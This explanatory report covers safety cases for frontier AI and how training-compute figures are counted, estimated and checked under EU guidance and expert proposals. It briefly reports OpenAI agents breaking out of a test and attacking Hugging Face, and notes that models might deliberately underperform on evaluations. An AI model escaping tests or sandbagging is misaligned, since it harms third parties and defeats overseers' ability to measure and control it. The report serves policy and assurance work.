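# Certifying compute and capability estimates used in AI safety cases

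## Safety cases and the estimates they rest on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe in a given use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and self-driving cars. Since about 2024, AI companies and governments have adopted the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Before a company trains, uses or releases such a model, it explains in writing why the risk is acceptable, and someone else checks the reasoning.

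Much of that reasoning depends on input estimates, which are numbers such as the amount of computation used to train the model, its score on a test of hacking skill, or a guess at how many criminals will try to misuse it. A developer can reason correctly and still reach a false conclusion because one input estimate was wrong. So an outsider deciding whether to believe a safety case has to ask where its numbers came from and who has checked them.

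### Origins and parts

The British nuclear industry introduced the formal safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains why the practice spread. Assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had meant following set design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole. Under a safety case, a system counts as unsafe until its developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Aviation also adopted the method. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram that links each claim to its support.

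Safety cases are widely used and practitioners mostly consider them effective, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence either way. They also acknowledge that some engineers think safety cases create false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and review.

A safety case has four parts. The objective is the claim the developer must establish, for example that a risk stays below a certain level. The argument is the chain of smaller claims that leads to the objective. The evidence (test results, expert reports, records) supports those smaller claims, and the scope lists the conditions and assumptions under which the case holds. Usually the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or a regulator decides.

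Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI model, with a scope that includes a training total of 1e26 FLOP. FLOP are floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, and 1e26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The objective is to keep the model's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million a year. Under an expiry rule in the scope, the developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and software, and for some further training. Once that further training exceeds a tenth of the original compute (here 1e25 FLOP), the developer has to write a new case, so the compute figure helps determine when the safety case expires. No test can observe a rate as low as one in ten million a year, so the developer has to derive it from other estimates, each with its own error.

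### A short inability argument

The sketch is an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model cannot do a particular harm even when someone tries to make it. Suppose a developer wants to offer a model to the public and worries that it could help an unskilled person break into a company's network. The argument might go like this, with invented figures.

1. The developer used 8e24 FLOP to train the model. Under the developer's own policy, a model below 1e25 FLOP needs only a short series of tests.
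2. In the short series, testers gave the model good tools and set it to break into a simulated company network 300 times. It never succeeded. Zero successes in 300 attempts still leave room for a true success rate of about 1% (at 95% confidence), so the developer works with 1%.
3. About 200 people a year will try such an attack with the model's help who would fail without it, and a successful attack costs the victim $1 million.
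4. The release therefore adds at most 200 × 0.01 × $1 million = $2 million a year in expected damage. The developer's limit is $10 million, so the model is safe enough to release.

Step 1 contains a compute figure. Step 2 contains a capability estimate, which is a statement of what the model can do under given test conditions. Step 3 contains two risk parameters that cannot be determined by testing the model.

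If the compute figure is wrong and the true total was 1.1e25 FLOP, the sum in step 4 still comes to $2 million. But the developer's own policy required different tests from the ones it ran, so it no longer has a reason to believe the 1%. The conclusion may well be true, but the safety case no longer justifies it. Errors in compute figures tend to cause harm indirectly like this, because a count of operations mostly determines which tests and rules apply to a model.

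An error in the capability estimate affects the claim more directly. For example, outsiders might write a better harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts) within a month of release, raising the model's success rate to 8%. Expected damage would then rise to $16 million a year, and the claim would be false. The break-even point is a success rate of 5%. The 1% in step 2 allows only for bad luck in 300 draws, not for testers who did not try hard enough or a simulated network that was harder or easier than a real one.

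The estimated attack rate can also be wrong. If 2,000 people a year attempt an attack instead of 200, expected damage is $20 million, even though the developer described the model accurately and every test result is correct. More testing of the model would not reveal this error. The relevant evidence comes from police forces, insurers and criminologists.

Small errors also multiply. Double the number of attempts, and the result is $4 million, well inside the limit; the same goes for doubling the success rate or the damage per attack. Double all three and the result is $16 million. A reviewer who checked the numbers one at a time, and asked of each whether a factor of two would matter, would pass every one of them and approve an unsafe release. (Errors in the other direction have a price too: a developer that overstates the attack rate tenfold will hold back a harmless model.)

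### Estimation, verification, standardisation, certification

People often use these four words interchangeably in discussions of AI safety. The statement in step 1, that the developer used 8e24 FLOP, is enough to show how they differ.

Estimation is how the developer arrives at the number. The developer might multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, their running time and the share of peak speed they reached. Each of these factors is somewhat uncertain, so the estimate should be a range around 8e24.

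Verification means checking the stated value against evidence. An auditor might compare it with the computing cluster's logs, with electricity use, or with the size of the model and its training data. The auditor would then find that the records are consistent with the stated value, inconsistent with it, or inconclusive.

Standardisation sets the rule for what counts towards a compute total, such as whether 8e24 includes failed runs or the computation another model used to write training data. Two developers with identical logs could truthfully report different totals under different rules. Verification would not make those totals comparable, because an auditor could confirm each one under the rule that produced it.

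In certification, an outside body formally states that the figure meets the standard, with a scope and an expiry date. It might certify that 8e24 is right to within 20%, under a named counting rule, for this version of the model, until the developer trains it further. With a 20% tolerance, the true total lies between 6.4e24 and 9.6e24, below the 1e25 threshold in step 1. With a 30% tolerance, it could be as high as 1.04e25, so the certificate would no longer establish which tests the model needs.

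A certificate of this sort covers only the number. The issuing body has not said that the model is safe, or even that 1e25 is a sensible threshold.

### Declaring and justifying assumptions

The argument from the test result in step 2 to the conclusion in step 4 relies on premises that the developer never wrote down, such as that the simulated network resembles real ones. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that regulators should require any developer who bases a safety claim on evaluations (tests of what a model can do) to publish a list of the assumptions behind them and justify each one. Outside experts would then review the justifications.

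For a model that already exists, they name three assumptions. The first is comprehensive threat modelling, meaning that the evaluators have thought of all the ways the model could cause harm. The second is the validity of proxy tasks. Evaluators can't have a model attack a real power grid, so they give it an easier stand-in task, and failure at that task is reassuring only if anyone who could do the real thing could also do the stand-in. The third is adequate elicitation, meaning that the evaluators have brought out the model's best performance, with whatever prompting, tools and extra training that takes.

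Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify all three when the risk is misuse by people. Experts can study how criminals work, though well-resourced states are harder to study, and evaluators can have advantages that the public lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training. They are much more doubtful about models that might act harmfully on their own. Such a model could find a way to cause harm that no human had considered, or one that doesn't require success at the proxy task, and it could deliberately underperform on the test.

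Developers also use evaluations to look ahead, by watching for precursor capabilities, weaker skills that ought to show up before the dangerous ones do. Here Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions. Three of them repeat the earlier list for models that nobody has built yet: evaluators have covered the future threats, the proxy tasks are good measures of the precursor capabilities, and elicitation of those capabilities is adequate. The other four are new:

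- the precursor capabilities are necessary, so that no model acquires the dangerous skill without them;
- there is a large enough gap in compute between the precursor and the dangerous capability for evaluators to catch the one before the other arrives;
- evaluators are tracking everything that raises capability, including changes in architecture, data and algorithms as well as total compute;
- evaluators can turn all this into accurate forecasts.

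A safety case that assumes a gap between the precursor and the dangerous skill depends on accurate compute figures. If a developer tests its model each time the training compute doubles, and the dangerous skill appears less than a doubling after the precursor, both can appear between two tests. Miscounting the compute can spread the tests further apart than intended. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody has a method for predicting whether there will be a gap or how large it will be. They say that tracking the inputs seems feasible if developers report honestly. Evaluators would need a track record for forecasts, and they have none.

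Requiring developers to declare their assumptions asks little of them and is hard to object to, except that publication could tip off attackers, and Barnett and Thiergart would allow such details to be withheld. The requirement to justify those assumptions is more demanding, because they want regulation that would stop development if the justifications were inadequate, and they hold that many of the assumptions cannot be well justified at present. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would therefore immediately halt much frontier development. Anyone who thinks evaluations give partial but real evidence of safety will find that too severe. Barnett and Thiergart agree that evaluations are informative and want developers to keep running them, but they object to presenting the results as proof of safety when the assumptions behind them are unsupported.

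### The criticism from safety engineering

Another objection comes from safety assurance, the field that developed the method. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York reviewed the AI literature and concluded that it uses the term "safety case" but omits much of the practice. They object mainly that writers on AI mostly treat a safety case as a justification written at the end, for a finished model about to go into use. In established industries, work on the safety case begins when development begins and continues until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft engines, arguing that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that not having crashed in testing is only one part of the case.

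The usual argument for adopting safety cases in AI is that they have worked in other industries. Feakins and colleagues point out that developers can't claim that track record if they don't carry over the techniques behind it.

They also found a flaw in a published template for a cyber inability argument, which is similar to the one above but fuller. The template bases the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyber attack directly on evidence, without explaining why that evidence supports the claim. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to fill this same gap. If a model failed 300 times, for example, the developer still needs a reason to conclude that it cannot help an attacker, and that reason will be some statement about proxy tasks and elicitation.

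British practice also differs from the example in requiring the risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", in addition to meeting any fixed limit. This means that the owner of the risk must keep reducing it until further effort would be grossly out of proportion to the gain. The developer with an estimate of $2 million and a limit of $10 million would therefore still have to show that getting to $1 million would take grossly disproportionate effort.

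The York group objects to a proposal to turn safety case arguments into fixed rules, because flexibility was the reason for having safety cases. But it would welcome industry standards for particular hazards, modelled on the graded integrity levels that car makers use.

The older methods might not work even if AI developers adopted them in full. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative techniques to struggle with systems as unpredictable as frontier models. Long (2026), a doctoral student in the same York research community, goes further in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* and doubts whether the methods suit advanced AI at all. Safety engineers usually assure a system for its intended use under specified conditions, and set deliberate abuse aside. The conditions for an AI system open to the public can't be specified so neatly, and the cyber case is entirely about deliberate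 abuse. The complaint about timing still seems right to act on now, because a developer can start its hazard analysis before training, but the case for adopting the rest of the older methods is weaker.

### How developers use safety cases now

Google DeepMind has built safety cases into its release process. Its policy defines critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could do severe harm without precautions. In a February 2025 update, Google DeepMind (2025) described a safety case as an assessable argument that the risks tied to those levels have been reduced to an acceptable level, and made general release conditional on approval by a corporate governance body. In September, the company extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of some models (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Version 3.1 of the policy, released in April 2026, added a set of "tracked" capability levels. Frontier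 Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement on the whole, but finds that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, early versions of Anthropic's policy defined capability levels with matching safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a chapter on Risk Reports, the nearest counterpart to a safety case, with rules on their contents, publication, redactions and external review. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has had the power to request an external review and to approve the choice of reviewers.

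OpenAI took up safety cases last and under pressure. In July 2026 its agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for success at tasks) continues. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

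According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's training safety guidelines, a member of another team must look for flaws in the safety case, assess the risk independently, and write a dissent that the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the case's contents. If a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, might invalidate the case, OpenAI has to start its plan for pausing every affected run.

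OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought that full compliance would put the company far ahead of present practice but still short of a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. By 18 November the company had gone further. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had already introduced safety cases, and a model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

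OpenAI's safety cases are no longer mainly inability arguments. The company assumes that its models could do harm, and argues from containment, monitoring and training that they won't. That changes which input estimates matter. OpenAI wants monitors with high recall, which is the share of harmful actions that a monitor catches. A safety case that relies on a monitor needs an estimate of its recall, just as the cyber example needed its 1%, but recall is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of the harmful actions that the monitor missed.

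Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an essay for the AI Futures Project, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover predicts that reviewers will therefore fall back on unprincipled judgments while under commercial pressure to say yes, and that companies will carry on as before with the reviewers' approval. Such judgments are also hard to turn into a written standard, Westover adds, which leaves room for favouritism between companies. The objection is strong against arguments from safeguards. It has less force against an inability argument for a weak model, because the inputs are at least the kind that outsiders could check, but fewer new frontier models will qualify for such an argument.

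Outsiders may also be unable to check these estimates in practice, which is a problem for OpenAI's latest proposal. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability limit. They would define the limits mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains that a model makes by reasoning in steps. The company has published its own values to help establish a common measure, but they come from its internal code, and third parties cannot verify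 them.

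## Training compute, what is counted and how it is calculated

A developer who reports a training compute total, such as 8e24 FLOP, must decide which operations to count and then estimate how many there were. The choice of which operations to count can change the total more than any measurement error.

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. It learns as software adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples and put it through reinforcement learning. They also use a lot of compute on runs they abandon halfway, on having older models write training text, and on training separate models to score the main one's answers. Everyone agrees that pre-training counts toward training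 compute, but there is disagreement about the later stages and this additional computing.

### The European Commission's rule

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 1e25 FLOP. The developer then has to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training but gives only a few examples of what that includes. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains in more detail what to count.

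As a general rule, the developer counts all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to what the model can do. This includes every operation that goes directly into updating the parameters, as well as the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material that a model wrote), unless the data is publicly available. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100, because it could not have picked the 10 without making the others. A developer that merges existing models or starts from an older one also counts the compute that went into those models.

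The Commission lets developers leave out the compute they spend on:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), which diagnose the model without improving it;
- research that helped only through what the staff learned from it, such as failed experiments;
- training the parent model in distillation, a method in which one model learns to imitate another;
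- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning;
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

Public synthetic data is on the list because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. But as worded, the exemption applies regardless of who generated the data. A developer could use 2e24 FLOP to generate synthetic text, publish it, and exclude that compute from the total.

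For models without systemic risk, the Commission uses a narrower count that covers only compute contributing directly to parameter updates, so one model can have two correct totals. The Commission applies a lower threshold to this count, and generally treats a model as general-purpose if it exceeds 1e23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The consultation draft set this threshold at 1e22 FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after concluding that the smallest models among its reference examples were academic or non-profit research projects and did not represent the models the Act should cover.

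The guidelines do not bind developers, but they will guide enforcement, according to the European Commission's summary web page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The counting rule appears to be unchanged since July 2025. In May 2026 the official download page, the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still offered the original text and listed no amendment. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly postponed deadlines for high-risk systems and left the core requirements alone, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. One law-firm bulletin, Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, which is probably a mistake for 18 July 2025, the date of the original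 guidelines.

### Three other rules

Outside experts advised the Commission during drafting. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), proposed asking two questions about any doubtful item: whether the computation directly updates the final model's parameters, and whether it creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. The developer would count the item if either answer is yes. The reasoning is that material any other developer could reuse is like an ordinary dataset, such as text from the web, and nobody counts the effort that went into producing that.

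On that reasoning, Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic text, public or private. They acknowledge that this fits poorly with the AI Act, whose preamble lists synthetic data generation among the things that count. The Commission followed the preamble. Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor items, as long as these together make up less than 20% of the total and the regulator hasn't asked about them.

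Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, instead propose that developers count everything they spend on a project, including abandoned branches and the training of any teacher model. They worry that developers will game any exemption by moving work into the exempt activity. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the training of R1, another DeepSeek model from which V3 had partly learned.

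Casper and colleagues' seven principles include two exemptions. Developers need not count open resources that they got free from others, though regulators may want to count anything the same developer released in the previous six months. Counting those releases would close the gap in the Commission's rule on public data. Developers could also leave out work done purely to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that they can't lower their count by doing less safety work. They would have to justify each exemption and estimate in an itemised report that auditors could check. Casper and colleagues also want a separate threshold for cost, because a developer can lower its compute by replacing machine-written data with human-written data, which costs more. The remaining principles allow reasonable estimates and require regular updates to the standards.

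Erben and colleagues oppose exempting safety work from the compute count, since techniques that make a model safer often make it more capable too. They seem to be right, at least for now. One kind of preference training, which teaches a model what answers people prefer, took about 5e20 FLOP for a model whose total was around 4e25, or roughly 0.001%. Developers lose almost nothing by counting this compute, so an exemption would do very little to reduce the temptation to skip safety training, and it would add a category for people to argue over.

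The third rule comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. Its brief, *Measuring Training Compute*, excludes abandoned branches and recomputation from the count and accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. Casper and colleagues object that developers could use such exclusions to keep much of their work away from regulators. The brief does not mention synthetic data or distillation.

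To see how much the choice matters, suppose the developer of the 8e24 model keeps the following ledger. The figures are invented.

| Item | FLOP | Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6e24 | yes | yes | yes |
| Parameter updates in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.5e24 | yes | yes | yes |
| The model's own attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning | 1.5e24 | yes | yes | yes |
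| Private synthetic text from an older in-house model | 1e24 | yes | no | yes |
| Training that older model as a teacher | 4e24 | no | no | yes |
| Training a reward model | 0.2e24 | no | no | yes |
| Abandoned runs | 2.3e24 | no | no | yes |
| **Total** | | **9e24** | **8e24** | **1.55e25** |

Only the last total is above 1e25. A developer who followed the Forum's brief would leave out the abandoned runs and would have to decide whether to count the synthetic text and the teacher.

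### Distillation, reinforcement learning and merged models

In distillation, the student model can learn from text that the teacher model wrote, or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run the teacher when it produces these probabilities specifically for the student, but never the compute used to train a teacher that was already finished. The Commission also exempts the teacher's training. So a developer could train a teacher with 5e25 FLOP, distil it into a student with 9e24 FLOP, and report the student as below the threshold even though it had learned much of what the teacher could do.

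Leaving the teacher's compute out of the student's total seems like a serious omission if the total is supposed to indicate capability. It is hard to correct because nobody can say how much of the teacher's 5e25 FLOP contributed to the student. If the developer adds the full amount, a small student that picked up one narrow skill gets the same total as a near copy of the teacher. Casper and colleagues accept that overstatement in exchange for a rule that is hard to game.

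Reward models and similar helper models matter less because they usually take little compute. The JRC study makes an exception when two models train against each other and neither could improve alone, in which case the developer counts the compute used to train both.

Reinforcement learning is where a careless counting rule causes the largest error, because the model has to produce attempts before it can learn from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move by search took about 5.4e13 FLOP, while learning from that move took about 1e11. A developer who counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. The search counts under the JRC study's second question, because the positions were useful only to that version of the model. The Commission's annex does not name reinforcement learning,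 but its general rule and the example of the 100 samples point to the same answer.

Post-training (everything after pre-training) makes up a growing share of the compute used to train language models. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. For DeepSeek's R1, a model that reasons in steps, they estimate that post-training took about 20% of the training budget. They say they know little about how other companies do post-training, because only DeepSeek published details. Outsiders therefore know least about what developers include in this growing part of the total.

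The rules differ most on merged models, though some cases are simple. Averaging several snapshots from one training run adds nothing to the total, since each snapshot builds on the one before. The JRC study's rule counts a shared base once, so if two specialised models share a base that took 6e24 FLOP and each specialisation took another 1e24, the merged model counts as 8e24 FLOP.

Suppose a developer joins ten models of 1e25 FLOP each into a mixture of experts, which runs each token through only some of its parts. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component, which gives 1e25 FLOP before any further training. The Commission tells developers to include the compute that went into the combined weights. If that means adding up all ten models, the total is 1e26 FLOP. The Frontier Model Forum would also add everything up if the developer then trained the combined model as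 a whole, so the industry's rule is stricter here than the independent experts'.

The argument for using the maximum rather than the sum is that joining models mostly reuses abilities they already had. Erben and colleagues admit that a developer could exploit this rule by hiding many large models behind one slightly larger one, though they had seen no evidence of anyone doing so. The rule is also hard to reconcile with their advice on models that handle both text and images, under which a developer who joins separately trained parts adds up their compute. The compute figure could then differ tenfold depending on what the developer calls the design. A sum is easier to apply consistently, and if it overstates what a merged model can do, the main drawback is some unnecessary testing.

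### From chips to operations

Once the developer knows what to count, it can calculate the training compute from the hardware. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can do at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. No run keeps a chip at that speed, because the chip spends time waiting for data from memory and for other calculations to finish. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is called its utilisation. For language models, it is typically between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues.

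At 40% utilisation, one H100 does about 396 trillion operations a second, or 1.42e18 an hour. A thousand of them running for a thousand hours (about six weeks) do 1.42e24. In general:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the running time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip and U is the utilisation. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds the results. In a run with 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every half hour, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log from every chip. Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulation because it shows how much compute a run used without revealing the model's design.

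A chip's peak speed depends on whether numbers are stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Each halving roughly doubles the number of operations the chip can do per second. The Commission, the JRC study and the Forum all count operations the same way in every format, so a developer doesn't convert between formats, but it does have to use the peak for the format it trained in. If it trained in 16 bits at 40% utilisation but used the 8-bit peak, its estimate would be about double the true figure. When a chip uses several formats and the operations in each can't be counted separately, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format, which errs on the high side.

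### From parameters and tokens to operations

The other method needs no information about the hardware. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, it multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. This takes 2 operations per parameter for every token.

The backward pass works out how to correct the error in that prediction. For each weight, the software calculates how the error depends on the weight, so that it can adjust it. It also calculates how the error depends on the number that came in, so that it can carry the correction back to the previous layer. Each calculation takes a multiplication and an addition, which makes 4 operations. Together with the forward pass that gives 6, so for P parameters and D training tokens:

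C ≈ 6 × P × D

The Commission illustrates this with unnamed real models. One with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to 6 × 3.8e9 × 3.3e12, or about 7.5e22 FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so it comes to about 1.3e23 FLOP and exceeds the 1e23 threshold, while the larger model falls below it.

These operation counts also give the compute for the Commission's 100 samples. Suppose the model wrote the samples itself and they are all equally long. Writing takes only forward passes, so the 100 samples take 100 × 2 = 200 units, and training on the best 10 takes 10 × 6 = 60. A developer who counted only the training would report 60 of the 260 units, less than a quarter. If a developer saves memory by running the whole forward pass a second time (recomputation), the chips do 8 operations per parameter and token instead of 6.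 A utilisation figure that includes those extra operations makes the hardware estimate a third higher than the Commission requires.

For a mixture-of-experts model, P has to be the number of active parameters, the ones used to process a given token. If a hypothetical model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token, and is trained on 10 trillion tokens, its training compute is 6 × 5e10 × 1e13 = 3e24 FLOP. Using all 1 trillion parameters would give 6e25 FLOP and wrongly put the model above the 1e25 threshold. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for dense models, in which every parameter is active.

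Some models also have parameters set to zero in a regular pattern, which lets suitable chips skip the multiplications that involve them. Erben and colleagues leave those multiplications out of the count. Casper and colleagues would count multiplications by zero, arguing that hardware performs them and developers use them to improve results.

The simple formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others, which grows with the length of the text. According to the Commission, a developer can ignore this computation when the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context, the text the model takes in at once. As written, the condition excludes no models, because one with a billion parameters would fail it only if its context approached 12 billion tokens. The Commission probably meant the model's width, which is a far smaller number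 and describes how much each layer handles at once.

The formula is harder to apply to unusual designs. BitNet replaces most multiplications with one-bit operations, and Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula might fall as low as 0.16 for such models. They calculated this by dividing 6 by BitNet's energy saving, which is about 38-fold. But a saving in energy doesn't show how many fewer operations a model performs, and under their own rule an operation counts the same at any precision.

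### When the two methods disagree

Among the Commission's examples is Model H, a language model with a billion parameters. It took 370,000 hours of H100 time, and the Commission assumes 50% utilisation:

370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89e14 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6e23 FLOP

The Commission rounds this to 6.5e23. It gives no token count for the model, but under the other formula the count would be 6.5e23 divided by 6 × 1e9, or about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as for any other model in the annex. If utilisation was only 20%, the count would still be about 43 trillion. So either this small model processed an extraordinary amount of text, or the chips spent much of their time on something other than its forward and backward passes, such as running a teacher model. The 1e23 threshold is based partly on examples like this one, although the model would stay above it even at 20% utilisation.

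Gaps are usually smaller than that. Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models for which developers had published enough information, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They want developers to report both estimates and use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. For estimates of 1e25 and 1.4e25, the geometric mean is 1.18e25. An annex to the same study recommends the harmonic mean instead, but that gives 1.17e25, so the inconsistency hardly matters. A large gap between the estimates would be a reason to look for missing items or a false report.

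The methods work well for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, all of them active. The simple formula gives 3.8e25 FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues report that a detailed calculation, which includes the computation for relating tokens to each other, gives 4.06e25. The difference is only about 6% because most of the training used texts of around 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used texts of 131,000.

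Meta used 16,384 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these do 6.5e18 operations a second, so they would reach 3.8e25 FLOP in about 68 days, or 27 million chip hours. Reaching the detailed figure would take about 72 days. The time to reach 3.8e25 would be 90 days at 30% utilisation and 54 days at 50%. All of these durations are plausible, since Erben and colleagues put the usual length of a frontier run at two to four months. Anyone who knows the chip hours can calculate the compute directly, since each million hours at 40% utilisation adds 1.42e24 FLOP.

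### The 30% margin

The Commission lets developers use any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. It allows this margin of error because developers may have to estimate before training has finished. They must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

With a 30% margin, a report of 8e24 means the true total could be anywhere between 5.6e24 and 1.04e25, so it doesn't settle whether the model is below 1e25. The same is true of any report between about 7.7e24 (1e25 divided by 1.3) and 1.43e25 (1e25 divided by 0.7). A report outside that range is enough to tell which side of 1e25 the model is on.

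A 30% margin can also be too narrow to cover the difference between the two methods. If they differ by the average factor of 1.4 and a developer reports the lower result, the higher one is 40% above it. The geometric mean would be within 20% of both. However, the margin could become too loose if a regulator combined it with the JRC study's allowance for minor items. A developer that left out just under 20% of the true total and underestimated the rest by as much as the margin permits could report 6.2e24 when the true total was 1e25.

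The margin covers only estimation errors, not the spread from 8e24 to 1.55e25 in the ledger above, so a safety case needs to state the counting rule next to the number. Where a threshold determines which tests the model gets, using the top of the range is the cautious choice, because the developer with the 8e24 figure then runs the fuller set of tests.

### Estimates from outside

Many developers don't publish a total, or leave out the details behind it. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates the missing figures with the same two formulas. It uses what the developer has disclosed about parameters, tokens, chips or training time, and fills in the rest with typical values. Erben and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison by the group, in which the two methods usually agreed and differed by a factor of two at most, even with some inputs guessed.

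The estimate depends heavily on how much information is missing. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which peak at roughly 300 trillion operations a second. An outsider who knew only this and assumed a run of two to four months at 20% to 60% utilisation would estimate between 7.8e24 and 4.7e25 FLOP, a sixfold range that includes the 1e25 threshold. Three months at 40% gives 2.3e25. For Llama 3.1 405B, where the answer is known, the same method gives a range from 1.7e25 to 1.0e26 and a middle value of 5.0e25, about a third above the simple formula's 3.8e25. That whole range is above the threshold, so a rough estimate is enough to show that the model exceeds it.

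Because estimates of individual models' compute are uncertain, so are counts of how many models a rule covers. The Stack reported that when the Commission published its guidelines, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the 1e23 FLOP level and another 126 that might have reached it. Forecasts are much less certain. Erben and colleagues used Epoch AI's data to project how many models would be above 1e25 FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, and their intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

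Outsiders also have trouble seeing the very items on which the counting rules differ. They can often learn the size of a cluster, or guess a model's parameters and tokens, but they usually can't tell how much private synthetic text the developer generated, how many attempts the model made in reinforcement learning, or whether it had a teacher model. An outside estimate based on parameter and token counts therefore mainly covers pre-training, and for a model like R1 it could miss a fifth of the total before any other error.

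## Checking a declared compute figure

A regulator who receives a declared total of 8e24 FLOP needs to find out whether that figure is right and whether the developer also trained models it never declared. A developer can avoid a threshold by understating a run or by hiding one, and most checks work against only one of these. For example, complete logs from a declared run won't help the regulator find a second run in another building.

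The regulator can start with the documentation that the EU AI Act requires. Erben and colleagues explain that providers of general-purpose models have to document their training compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption, and that the EU's AI Office can request the documents.

### Comparing the developer's own estimates

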